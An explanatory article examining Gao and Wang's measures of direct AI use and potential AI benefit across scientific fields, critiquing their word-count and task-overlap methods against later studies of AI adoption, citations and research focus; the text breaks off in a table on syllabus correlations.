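# Dashun Wang on AI's potential and actual use across scientific fields

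## The study and its measure of actual AI use

In October 2024, Jian Gao and Dashun Wang of Northwestern University published *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, an estimate of how much each field of science uses artificial intelligence (AI) and how much it stands to gain from it. They give each field two scores. The direct AI use score reflects how often the field's papers mention AI methods, and the potential AI benefit score reflects how far its ordinary tasks overlap with tasks that AI can perform. They compare both scores with what university courses teach and with the make-up of the scientific workforce.

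Wang is a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and directs its Center for Science of Science and Innovation. Wang trained as a physicist, and Northwestern's directory page *Dashun Wang* lists a 2013 doctorate in physics from Northeastern University. Gao worked at the same center during the study and is now an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong, whose page *Prof. GAO Jian* lists computational social science as a main interest. Both work in the science of science, a field that studies research itself using data on papers, citations, patents and careers. Wang's website, under the heading *How can Big Data help us understand human behavior, social networks*, describes the field as a quest to turn scientific methods "upon science itself".

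When Gao and Wang began their study, AI had already produced some celebrated scientific results, most notably in predicting protein structures. But most AI systems of the time solved narrow, well-defined problems, and much of science involves finding the problem. A few famous cases could not show whether AI was useful to research in general. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), they wanted to know how AI benefits science now, how it might do so later, and whether universities are preparing young scientists for it.

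### The data and the versions

Gao and Wang take their publication records from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft has since retired. The records cover 74.6 million journal articles, conference papers, books and book chapters from 1960 to 2019. Microsoft's software had tagged each item by topic, and Gao and Wang kept the best-fitting tag from 19 broad disciplines, such as biology, and the best-fitting tag from 292 fields within them, such as biotechnology. They also use 7.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2019, but only to calculate the potential AI benefit score.

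The researchers ended their data in 2019 to exclude the COVID-19 pandemic and its effect on publishing. A major drawback, which they list among the study's limitations, is that the figures predate the spread of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

The study exists in several versions with different numbers. The April 2023 preprint, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (Gao and Wang, 2023), covers 87.6 million publications and searches only their titles for AI terms. The June 2024 revision and the October 2024 journal article use a smaller set of 74.6 million and search abstracts as well. The score's name also changed, from "direct AI impact" in the preprint to "direct AI use" in the article. The newer name is better because the score doesn't measure whether AI changed the outcome of anyone's research.

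### From AI terms to a score

Gao and Wang start with papers about AI itself, taking every publication that Microsoft's software had placed in one of five computer-science fields: machine learning, artificial intelligence, computer vision, natural language processing and pattern recognition. The software classified papers by overall topic, so a paper can be in the set without containing any of those five names.

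They extract n-grams, here meaning phrases of two or three words such as "deep learning" or "convolutional neural network", from the titles and abstracts of these AI papers. To produce a list of AI n-grams, they standardize the word forms, keep the phrases that match the database's own list of AI concepts, and remove by hand the ones that are too generic.

Next comes the frequency of each AI n-gram, measured twice. For AI research, they count its appearances in all AI papers from 1960 up to the year in question and divide by the number of those papers. For the field under study, they count its appearances in that single year's papers and divide by the number of papers the field published that year. The direct AI use score is the dot product of the two lists. In other words, they multiply the two frequencies for each AI n-gram and add up the results:

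direct AI use score = Σ (mentions per AI paper × mentions per paper in the field)

An invented example with two terms illustrates the weighting. Suppose "deep learning" appears 0.30 times per AI paper, and "random forest", an older method that combines many decision trees, appears 0.05 times. In one field's papers, "deep learning" appears 0.02 times per paper and "random forest" appears 0.10 times.

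| AI n-gram (invented figures) | Mentions per AI paper | Mentions per paper in the field | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| deep learning | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| random forest | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Direct AI use score | | | 0.011 |

The field's papers mention random forests five times as often as deep learning, yet random forests add less to its score. A second invented field with the frequencies reversed, 0.10 for deep learning and 0.02 for random forests, would score 0.030 + 0.001 = 0.031, almost three times as high, although its papers mention AI exactly as often. So the score depends both on how often a field's papers mention AI and on how closely their vocabulary matches that of AI researchers. A discipline that relies on a well-tested older technique will look less advanced than one that has moved to whatever dominates AI papers.

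Gao and Wang justify the weighting by arguing that some terms represent AI research better than others, and they try two alternatives. One gives every AI n-gram the same weight, so that both invented fields would score 0.12. They find that the results correlate highly with the original scores, which supports the general picture, though individual fields among the 292 could still shift. The other alternative is a weaker test than it appears, because it divides every field's score for a given year by the same number and so cannot change the ranking of fields within that year.

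### Growth since 2015

On this measure, AI use rose across the disciplines over two decades, with a sharp acceleration around 2015. The score for computer science rose from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019. These percentages are sums of products like the 0.011 above, which would appear as 1.1%, not shares of papers that use AI. In the invented field, a score of 1.1% corresponds to 12 mentions of AI terms per hundred papers. The scores are useful mainly for comparing fields and years.

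The terms behind the rise are mostly familiar. Gao and Wang find "machine learning", "deep learning" and "random forest" among the five most frequent AI n-grams in both biology and economics in 2019. In physics, according to the preprint, "neural network" had become the tenth most frequent phrase of all, ahead of "gravitational wave". "Support vector machine", popular a decade earlier, was fading, while "deep learning" had risen after a long period of little use and "generative adversarial network" was new.

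Because of that turnover, a discipline's score can rise even if its authors don't mention AI more often, since the terms they already mention may have become more common in AI papers and so carry more weight. To separate this effect from growth in mentions, Gao and Wang recalculated the scores for 2015 to 2019 with the AI terms and their weights fixed as they were in 2015, but with each discipline's actual papers from each year. In 2019, the actual score was higher than the recalculated one by 37% for computer science, 30% for sociology, 24% for physics, engineering and psychology, 22% for biology and 14% for economics. The average over the disciplines was 22%.

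The figures that Kellogg Insight presents as increases between 2015 and 2019 "compared with a hypothetical control" are differences between two versions of the 2019 score, not growth rates. Gao and Wang conclude from these differences that new AI capabilities are associated with the steep rise, and that the sciences draw especially on the latest advances. The test supports this up to a point, because it shows that researchers in other disciplines were following AI's current vocabulary and not simply repeating the terms of 2015. But new capabilities are hard to distinguish from newly popular terms in a word count. "Deep learning", for example, existed before 2015 with a lower weight, and the frozen score removes its later gain in weight along with the new terms. A physicist who applied a 2014 technique in 2019 under a name that had since become popular would still add to the difference between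 the scores.

### Whether a mention is a use

The measure depends on the assumption that scientists who name an AI method in a title or abstract have used it. Gao and Wang acknowledge in the preprint's supplement that some of these papers may "simply discuss AI". They write that it would be ideal to scan full texts, especially the methods sections, but no systematic collection of full texts was available.

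The researchers checked the word search by hand. They drew 100 papers at random from all those with at least one AI n-gram and judged whether each used AI. Fourteen belonged to the five AI fields, 69 applied AI to something else, and 17 did not use AI. The precision, or share of flagged papers that were correctly flagged, was therefore about 0.83. The wrongly flagged papers tended to contain rarer terms, which carry little weight in the score, so they probably distort it less than the 17% error rate suggests.

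The study estimated recall, the share of true cases that the method catches, using another 100 papers from four AI and machine-learning categories of the preprint server arXiv. The method missed 12 of them, and the study put recall at about 0.87. This figure is a less reliable guide to the rest of science, because people who post a paper under machine learning nearly always mention machine learning in the abstract. AI use is harder to detect when a biologist runs a random forest in one step of an analysis and writes the abstract about biology, and a sample of AI papers contains very few such cases.

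*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a more recent study, gives a better idea of the size of the problem by separating adopting AI as a research method from merely using its vocabulary. It covers 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 in OpenAlex, the successor to Microsoft's database. The researchers used a language model to process each abstract in two steps, rather than searching for words. The model first copied out the sentences describing the study's methods, then listed the methods in them and classified each as AI or not. A paper that mentions AI only in passing should drop out at the first step.

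To validate the model's classifications, five people coded 911 abstracts, with three people on each. Against the labels the coders agreed on, the model's AI classification had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2%. The task is not easy for humans either, and the coders agreed with one another on 75.4% of these classifications. Because recall was higher than precision, the coded sample must contain more false positives than false negatives. Castro-Torres and colleagues report the opposite and find this reassuring, since it would mean they are unlikely to overstate adoption.

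Castro-Torres and colleagues compared AI adoption with plain word counts, and their results bear on the direct AI use score. Papers containing one of 60 AI terms consistently outnumber papers that adopt AI in the physical sciences and engineering, and also in the social sciences and humanities. The researchers suggest that engineers name AI methods because they develop them, while social scientists often write about AI as a subject, such as its effects on society. The two counts stayed close until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences, after which mentions outnumbered adoptions there too. A score based on mentions will therefore overstate AI use somewhat more in sociology than in, say, physiology.

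The growth itself survives the stricter definition. Adoption took off around 2015 or 2016 in all four of their broad domains, and between 2005 and 2024 it grew at least fourfold in every field except control and systems engineering, which had started early. The levels remain modest and very uneven. Among works that report any method, these shares adopted AI in 2024:

| Domain | Share adopting AI, 2024 | Leading field |
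|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business, management and accounting, 5.7% |

In education, in the arts and humanities, and in ecology the share was below 1%.

These shares are almost certainly too low, because they also come from abstracts. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran the same procedure on the methods sections of about 348,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE and found AI methods in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% of the same articles' abstracts. Searching only the abstracts would therefore have missed nearly three quarters of the AI use found in the methods sections. This comparison calls for some caution, because PLOS ONE favors empirical work and nobody checked the methods-section results for false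 positives.

The omissions vary by field, which matters because the study compares fields. The full-text share was 3.4 times the abstract share in the physical sciences and engineering (17.0% against 5.0%), and 4.7 times in the social sciences and humanities (11.2% against 2.4%). Abstracts therefore make the social sciences look further behind than they are, which works against the inflation from papers that only discuss AI. Nobody has measured which of the two errors is larger for a given field.

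Up to 2019, the whole period that Gao and Wang cover, abstracts showed AI use in 1.1% of the PLOS ONE articles and full texts showed it in 5.6%. For 2020 to 2024, the figures were 4.6% and 12.4%. Adoption roughly quadrupled when measured by abstracts and doubled when measured by full texts. Part of the steep rise in abstract-based measures must come from scientists starting to mention AI in their abstracts when they would earlier have mentioned it only in the methods section.

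Even the full texts of papers would not reveal all AI use. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. In it, 81% said they had used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to aid their research at least once. Only 20% made use more than once a week of coding agents, which are programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that write and run analysis code on their own. This share also varied widely by discipline, from 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists to 6% in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used such agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Respondents with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names.

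The respondents are not a representative sample. Anthropic recruited them for an experiment that offered accounts with its own product, and it expects that they use AI more than the colleagues who did not reply. Even after a large adjustment for this bias, 81% would be far above the 2.8% of social science and humanities works that named an AI method in 2024. The two figures differ in year and population, but most of the gap comes from what they count. The most common use in the survey was writing code for quantitative analysis, followed by editing prose. If an economist has an agent write the code for a regression, the paper's abstract will name the regression and not the agent, so the 2.8% would not include that paper.

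## How a field's potential benefit from AI is estimated

The direct AI use score depends on what scientists report having done with AI. With the potential AI benefit score, Gao and Wang try to estimate where AI could help, including in fields whose researchers have hardly tried it. They assume that a field can benefit from AI if its basic tasks are tasks that AI performs. They use the titles of papers and patents to list what AI does and what each field does.

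### An idea from labor economics

The technique comes from research on automation and jobs. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured how exposed each occupation is to a technology by comparing pairs of verbs and objects in patents with those in descriptions of the occupation's tasks. For instance, if AI patents often mention diagnosing a disease and a job description includes the same words, the job counts as exposed. According to the think tank Brookings, Webb compiled 8,000 such pairs from 16,400 AI patents.

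Webb first tried the method on software and industrial robots, whose effects were already visible in employment data. Employment and wages had fallen in occupations that scored as highly exposed. Gao and Wang cite this line of research to support their own measure but offer no comparable historical test for science. Such a test would require an earlier research technology and a record of which fields gained from it.

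They also interpret the overlap differently. Webb treats it as a sign that a machine may take over part of someone's job, while Gao and Wang treat it as a sign that a field may benefit. Both can be true, since a field can advance faster while some of its members lose work, but the overlap alone doesn't show who gains.

### From titles to a list of tasks

Gao and Wang build the list of AI's tasks from the papers in the five AI fields and from about 132,000 AI patents. They identify the patents by their classification codes and key phrases in their titles.

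A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, finds the verbs in each title and their direct objects. From the title "Using Bayesian networks to analyze medical data", it extracts "use network" and "analyze data". As with the AI n-grams, the researchers standardize the words and check by hand for pairs that are too generic. They also group words with similar meanings. Like Webb, they use only titles, reasoning that abstracts contain more noise.

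Each verb–noun pair's share is its count divided by the total count of all pairs. Gao and Wang calculate the shares separately for AI papers and AI patents and then average them, so the two sources have equal weight regardless of size. AI's list accumulates pairs from 1960 onward, while a field's list covers papers from a single year.

Finally, they discount pairs that turn up almost everywhere, using a standard weighting called tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its usual form, tf-idf multiplies a term's frequency by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents in a collection and n is the number that contain the term. The logarithm is zero for a term that occurs in every document and grows as the term becomes rarer. Without this step, a field could look close to AI just because both have many titles about improving a method.

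### The formula and an example

Like the direct AI use score, the potential AI benefit score is a dot product, but with a division added:

potential AI benefit score = Σ (field's share × AI's share) ÷ Σ (AI's share × AI's share)

The divisor is AI's overlap with itself. It is the same for every field in a given year, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Gao and Wang include it to make different years comparable.

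The following example is invented and leaves out tf-idf:

| Task (invented shares) | AI | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| predict structure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| analyze data | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| recognize pattern | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| sequence gene | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Overlap with AI | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Potential AI benefit score | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

AI's overlap with itself is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Field A's overlap with AI is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.17, so its score is 0.17/0.38 = 0.45. Field B shares only one task with AI, but its overlap is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so its score is 0.20/0.38 = 0.53.

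Field B scores higher, even though only 40% of its tasks are on AI's list compared with 50% of Field A's, because its one shared task is the most common task in AI research. A field that did nothing but predict structures would score 0.50/0.38 = 1.32, more than AI itself, so the score is not the percentage of a field's work that AI can do.

### Biology and the choice of formula

The highest-scoring field in biology is "biological system", which Kellogg Insight describes as the computational modeling of interactions within organisms. Many of its common tasks, such as "extract feature", "detect object" and "improve prediction", are also common in AI research. It ranks seventh among all fields outside computer science, behind nuclear medicine, remote sensing and several branches of engineering. Gao and Wang point out that it is also the field of the paper on AlphaFold, the protein-structure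 system from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaFold's success is encouraging for the ranking, but one success is a weak test of a ranking of 292 fields, especially when the field was already computational.

Kellogg Insight reports that tasks in biological systems were four times as likely to be affected by AI as tasks in horticulture or food science. Because the score measures overlap rather than probability, "four times the overlap" would be more accurate.

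Gao and Wang check the formula against two alternatives. One weights every task on AI's list equally, and its scores correlate with the original scores at r = 0.95. The other divides each field's overlap with AI by the field's overlap with itself, and its scores correlate with the originals at r = 0.90.

Even with these high correlations, individual fields can change places. In the invented example, both alternatives reverse the order. With equal weights, Field A scores 0.50 and Field B 0.40. With division by the field's own overlap, they score 0.40 and 0.38. A more basic limitation is that all three formulas use the same verb–noun pairs from the same titles, so their agreement is no evidence that the pairs capture what AI can do. It does show that the choice of formula matters little for the overall picture.

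### Whether overlap means benefit

A verb–noun pair in the title of an AI paper shows that AI researchers work on a task, but not that AI does it well. Gao and Wang acknowledge that dividing by AI's self-overlap assumes AI can perform every research task they infer from AI papers. Patents are slightly better evidence, because a patent suggests that someone expects the invention to be worth money, but the invention can still perform worse than a scientist. How often a task appears in titles is also an unreliable measure of AI's ability, because researchers may write about a difficult problem for decades and stop once they have solved it.

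In the Bayesian networks example, the parser drops "Bayesian" and "medical", which identify the method and the subject. The remaining phrase, "analyze data", could describe work in almost any science. Similarly, astronomers detect objects in telescope images and marine biologists detect them in sonar recordings, but a system trained for one task may be useless for the other. Gao and Wang acknowledge that the same AI capability may bring different benefits to different fields.

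The method also misses tasks in titles that have no verb. DeepMind's 2021 article on AlphaFold, which Gao and Wang cite, is titled "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold". The title has no verb with an object, so a parser that worked correctly would extract no task from it, even though AlphaFold is one of AI's best-known contributions to science. Parsers also make mistakes. One of the ten AI tasks that Gao and Wang plot is "pose estimation", the name of a problem in computer vision, apparently because the program parsed "pose" as a verb.

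Some benefits never appear as tasks in titles. Gao and Wang mention easier access to information, automation of routine work and help for a scientist's intuition. They also mention spillovers, such as an AI system's discovery of faster ways to multiply matrices, which could speed up computation in many fields. They conclude that their framework may underestimate the full benefits. This is plausible for the total, but the errors described above can make an individual field's score too high or too low.

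### Capabilities after 2019

Like the rest of the data, AI's task list ends in 2019, and it reflected progress slowly even within the study period. Gao and Wang find that the potential AI benefit scores for 2019 are only about 5% higher than they would be with AI's capabilities fixed as of 2015, a much smaller difference than for the direct AI use scores. This must be partly because the list accumulates over six decades, so a few new years change it little. It is also because task names don't reflect quality, so a poor object detector and an excellent one both count as "detect object".

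In the 2019 data, the three highest-scoring fields within physics were medical physics, acoustics and meteorology. AI has since become much more capable in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from areas such as quantum field theory, gravitation and fluid flow. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring areas much longer. Without human hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 98% of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. It still answered 92% correctly without internet access, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature.

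These results also expose a weakness in the premise. How much a field gains from AI depends on whether AI performs the tasks that are holding the field back, and a list of shared tasks doesn't show which those are. Most of the problems adapt a known calculation to a new setting. Chandra and colleagues stress that such calculations come late in the scientific process, after physicists have constructed a theory, asked the right questions of it and turned those questions into something they can calculate. As of October 2026, autonomous agents had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem.

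What AI can do at a given time also depends on the model. With internet access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved 54% of the same problems. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a different set of theoretical-physics problems, in which they had to derive published results. The models solved between 49% and 68% of them.

Repeating the study with current titles would not fully solve the problem. A title can name the purpose of a narrow AI system, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks that no title lists. For example, the full title of *TheoPhysEval* begins "Assessing AI agents", so the parser would extract the pair "assess agent", which has nothing to do with physics.

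### Estimates and recorded use

Several recent studies have compared estimates of AI exposure with records of what people actually use AI for, though in occupations rather than research fields. One of them, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), matched millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to a US database of job tasks. Using his method, Webb had predicted the highest exposure around the 90th percentile of wages. Claude use peaked in mid-to-high-wage occupations such as programming and was much lower at the very top, for example among anesthesiologists. Handa and colleagues suggest that costs, regulation and organizational readiness may hold back adoption in the best-paid occupations.

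Other comparisons start from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, in which GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The ratings hold up fairly well as a general guide. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues scored occupations using 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and their scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings. The ratings underestimated AI's relevance to some information work, such as proofreading. Handa and colleagues found more use in science, and less in healthcare, than they had expected from the ratings.

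The ratings are much less useful for predicting how much AI will be used. In a 2026 study of the labor market, Anthropic found that 97% of recorded Claude use went to tasks rated feasible. Yet in computer and mathematical occupations, where 94% of tasks were rated feasible, Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic's explanations include the limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks. For example, a language model could speed up the authorization of drug refills, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this task.

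Recorded use is an imperfect test of these estimates, however. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that Anthropic's coverage measure includes a task only if the 2023 ratings class it as feasible, so it is not independent of the estimates it is used to test. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched show any Claude use on this measure. For the rest, workers may use another company's product, or may use AI too rarely to reach the threshold of 100 observations. Conversations are also hard to assign to tasks. According to *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the top 5% of tasks account for 57% of generative AI use in chat data but only 19% in a survey of workers.

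This evidence supports a modest reading of the potential AI benefit score, because overlap between tasks and AI capabilities can indicate roughly where AI is relevant but poorly predicts how much people will use it. Mouchel and colleagues also find that the number of workers who count as exposed depends heavily on how much weight is given to tasks that AI could speed up only with software that nobody has built yet. They call this "a choice that no data can settle", and they recommend reporting results under the alternatives and re-estimating them as systems change. Gao and Wang make this choice implicitly, since a task on AI's list counts toward a field's score whether or not anyone has built a tool that the field's researchers could use.

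## Where potential and use diverge

Across the 292 fields, Gao and Wang's scores for direct AI use and potential AI benefit produce nearly the same ranking, so most fields with high potential already use AI more than others do. Disciplines, however, differ much more in use than in potential. Some individual fields also underuse AI, meaning their use score is low relative to their potential score.

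### Similar rankings, different spreads

To compare the scores, Gao and Wang convert both to percentiles, with the lowest field at 0 and the highest at 100. The two percentiles correlate at r = 0.891 (95% confidence interval 0.865 to 0.913). In nine of the 19 disciplines, the same three fields lead on both scores. In business, for instance, they are risk analysis, actuarial science and process management.

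Even a correlation this high implies that a field's use typically differs from what its potential would predict by about 13 percentile points, or about 38 places in a ranking of 292.

Percentiles also don't show how far apart the scores are, since neighboring fields are one place apart whether their scores differ by 1% or by a factor of ten. Gao and Wang report in the supplement to their June 2024 preprint that the disciplines' direct AI use scores differ by a factor of up to about 100. The potential AI benefit scores differ much less. In the article's charts, the axis for disciplines other than computer science covers a factor of about 100 for use and about 10 for potential. Gao and Wang take the narrower range as a sign that AI may be widely applicable in science, including in disciplines that hardly use it.

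The difference in spread could also come from how they calculate the scores. A discipline that rarely names AI methods can have a use score close to zero. Its potential score is unlikely to fall as far, because researchers in almost every discipline analyze data or build models, and the discount for common tasks only reduces this overlap. The use score also multiplies two frequencies. If one discipline mentions AI terms a tenth as often as another, and its preferred terms are a tenth as common in AI papers, its score is a hundredth as high. Reporting habits probably widen the spread further, because abstracts leave out more of the AI use in the social sciences and humanities than in the physical sciences and engineering.

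Discipline averages also hide large differences between fields. Medicine has middling scores overall, but nuclear medicine has the highest potential score of any field outside computer science and the highest use of any field in medicine.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The potential and use scores have different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap between them. The direct AI use score depends on mentions per paper, while the potential AI benefit score is relative to AI research, which scores 1. For example, a field with a potential score of 0.20 and a use score of 0.01 doesn't have 0.19 of unused potential.

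Subtracting percentiles makes more sense, but the differences must average zero, so if some fields rank lower in use than in potential, others must rank higher. The comparison can show which fields lag behind the rest, but not whether science as a whole uses too little AI, because the percentiles would be the same if every field doubled its use score.

The potential and use scores may also agree more closely than they should, because both come from the same papers. This is an inference that Gao and Wang do not test. When researchers in a field take up AI, some start writing titles about detecting objects or learning representations. Those titles raise the field's potential score, while the new mentions of AI raise its use score.

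An invented example shows roughly how large this effect could be, again leaving out the discount for common tasks. Suppose a field's ordinary titles would give it a potential score of 0.10, while the titles of its AI papers match AI research closely enough to score 1. If 1% of the tasks in the field's titles come from AI papers, its score rises to 0.109. If 20% do, it rises to 0.28, although the rest of the field's work is unchanged. The effect is therefore probably small in most fields but could be large in those that use AI heavily. Recalculating the potential scores without the titles of papers that mention AI would show how large it is.

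### Fields with less use than expected

In the main text of the April 2023 preprint, Gao and Wang name five fields in which the two scores differ especially strongly: nuclear engineering, biotechnology, petrology, inorganic chemistry and business administration. The context suggests that potential is the higher score. At that time they searched only titles for AI terms, so the list may not hold for the later scores. The main text of the journal article has no such list.

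In the supplement to the June 2024 preprint, Gao and Wang take a more systematic approach, though they name no fields. They fit a regression line that predicts each field's direct use in 2019 from its potential, and rank the fields by their distance from the line. They then compare fields that use more AI than the line predicts with fields that use less, leaving out a third group that belongs to neither.

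Fields that use AI more than expected have a higher share of AI papers co-written by field specialists and AI researchers. They also have a higher AI education level, meaning that AI publications make up more of the reading in their course syllabi. Both differences are statistically significant (P < 0.001). Gao and Wang also found that fields that moved from less use than expected to more between 2000 and 2019 had more collaboration and more AI education than fields that moved the other way.

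They see this as support for the hypothesis that a lack of collaborators and training holds back AI use. Causation could also run the other way, since a field that takes up AI attracts computer scientists and gives its teachers more AI papers to assign. The comparison over time doesn't resolve this, because the main measure of AI education uses syllabi from 2014 to 2018, near the end of the period in which the fields changed groups.

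The education data are also coarse. Gao and Wang could match the syllabi to at most 45 disciplines and fields, so the comparison either omits most of the 292 fields or gives many of them the value for their whole discipline. They call the analysis "far from being conclusive", and they appear to have removed it before publication, judging by the numbering of the article's supplementary figures.

A field can also be far from the line because one of its scores is wrong. Neuroscience ranks third in biology for direct use but is not among biology's top ten fields for potential, which include fishery and horticulture. Some of its apparent AI terms might refer to networks of real neurons. But Castro-Torres and colleagues, who classified methods instead of counting words, also found that neuroscience led the life sciences in adopting AI. So its high use is probably real and its potential score too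 low.

The opposite error would make AI look underused. Mathematics education has the highest potential score in psychology but is not among the top three fields for use. "Learn representation" and "learn model" are among the most common AI tasks, and papers about how students learn mathematics may contain similar phrases. If so, part of the field's potential score comes from matching phrases that use "learn" in different senses.

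### The citation premium

Gao and Wang offer citations as another sign that some fields could gain from using more AI. They find that papers that mention AI terms are, on average across disciplines, 1.816 times as likely as other papers to be hits, meaning in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. The ratio is above 1 in 18 of the 19 disciplines. Papers that mention AI terms also get a slightly larger share of their citations from outside their own field, 1.069 times as large on average, though this ratio is above 1 in only 11 disciplines.

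The hit rate of AI papers tends to be higher in fields that use AI less (r = –0.378). Gao and Wang conclude that disciplines that seem distant from AI may benefit substantially from using it.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic. Only 5% of a field's papers can be hits, so if every paper in the field mentioned AI, the hit rate of its AI papers would have to be 5%. If AI papers were twice as likely as others to be hits in two fields, their hit rate would be 9.9% in a field where they make up 1% of all papers, but only 6.7% in a field where they make up half. This effect matters mainly in fields with many AI papers, so it is unlikely to explain differences among fields that rarely use AI.

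Selection is a more serious problem in fields where few scientists use AI. Those scientists may have the best data, the most money or the most suitable questions, and their papers might have attracted more citations anyway. Even if AI caused the whole citation premium, the average gain among these early users would not show how much the next scientist to try it would gain. Gao and Wang warn that the premium "is a correlation and does not imply causality".

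Individual careers provide somewhat better evidence. Researchers' hit rates tend to rise right after their first AI paper. Because this analysis compares people with their earlier selves, lasting differences in talent cannot explain the rise, but a new grant or coauthor could. The analysis also includes only researchers who published at least three AI papers, so it leaves out anyone who tried AI once, gained nothing and gave up.

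### Individual gains and narrower research

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues also find large advantages for scientists who use AI. They studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize AI research from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

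AI papers received almost twice as many citations per year as other papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a research project, compared with 8.70 years for the others. The advantages in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They believe AI itself contributes to these advantages but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

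One reason for caution is that Hao and colleagues' career analysis counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user. Scientists who publish a lot have more chances to qualify, so AI users would tend to be more prolific even if AI did nothing for them.

The study's other main finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a second language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from the center of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

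They also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. This happened 22% less often when the earlier work used AI. They interpret this to mean that AI draws many scientists to the same popular problems without leading them to build on each other's results. Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with about 22% of the papers receiving 80% of the citations.

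Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, a stronger claim than their measurement supports. They compare AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. If AI papers add to existing research, science covers at least as many topics as before. The range shrinks only if scientists abandon other topics to work with AI, which the comparison doesn't show. Papers that share any method may also lie closer together because their abstracts share vocabulary. Repeating the measurement for papers that use another technique, such as X-ray crystallography, would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

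In one contrary result, an AI paper and the papers that cite it cover a 3.46% wider range of topics, on average, than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it. Hao and colleagues also accept that overlapping work can help with replication and produce more reliable answers to important questions.

These findings make it harder to call low use a loss. The citation premium gives individual scientists a reason to adopt AI, but a whole field cannot raise its share of hit papers, which is 5% by definition. If everyone in the field adopted AI, the advantage over colleagues would disappear, and any remaining benefit would have to be better or faster research, which Gao and Wang don't measure. A field with few AI papers might be missing that benefit, or its researchers might be working on questions that AI does little to help answer.

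Which of these is true may often depend on how much data is available. Hao and colleagues find that AI research concentrates on topics with abundant data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority make almost no difference. A lack of data may therefore also explain why some fields use less AI than their potential score predicts. Researchers in a field may want to predict structures, a task on AI's list, but have too few measured structures to train a system. The field's potential score would be just as high if it had millions of them, because the score counts only the task. Hiring AI specialists or adding AI courses would achieve little until someone collected the data.

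General-purpose models may ease this constraint because scientists can often use them without training them on data from their field. Hao and colleagues find similar patterns since 2023, which they treat as the start of the generative AI era, but they describe that part of their analysis as preliminary.

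## What the authors conclude about training and funding

Gao and Wang emphasize a lack of training as a reason a field may use little AI, though missing data could be another. They find that, outside three computational disciplines, how much AI a discipline teaches is only loosely related to how much it uses or could use. They call this the AI use–AI training gap, which Wang described to Kellogg Insight as "the crucial insight of the paper".

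### The syllabus measure

Gao and Wang estimate how much AI each discipline teaches using the Open Syllabus Project, a database of university course documents. They use 4.2 million English-language syllabi from 2000 to 2018, each with an academic field and a list of the works it cites. They match these works to their publication records to identify those in the five AI fields. A discipline's AI education level is the share of AI publications among all the works its syllabi cite.

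The main analysis covers only syllabi from 2014 to 2018 with at least five references, because longer reading lists are more typical of graduate and research-oriented courses. Gao and Wang then correlate the AI education level with both scores, first for all 17 disciplines with syllabus data and then without computer science, engineering and mathematics:

| Correlation of AI education level with | All 17 disciplines | 14 disciplines | 95% interval for the 14 |
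|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI use score | 0.694 (P = 0.002) | 0.493 (P = 0.074) | –0.051 to 0.811 |
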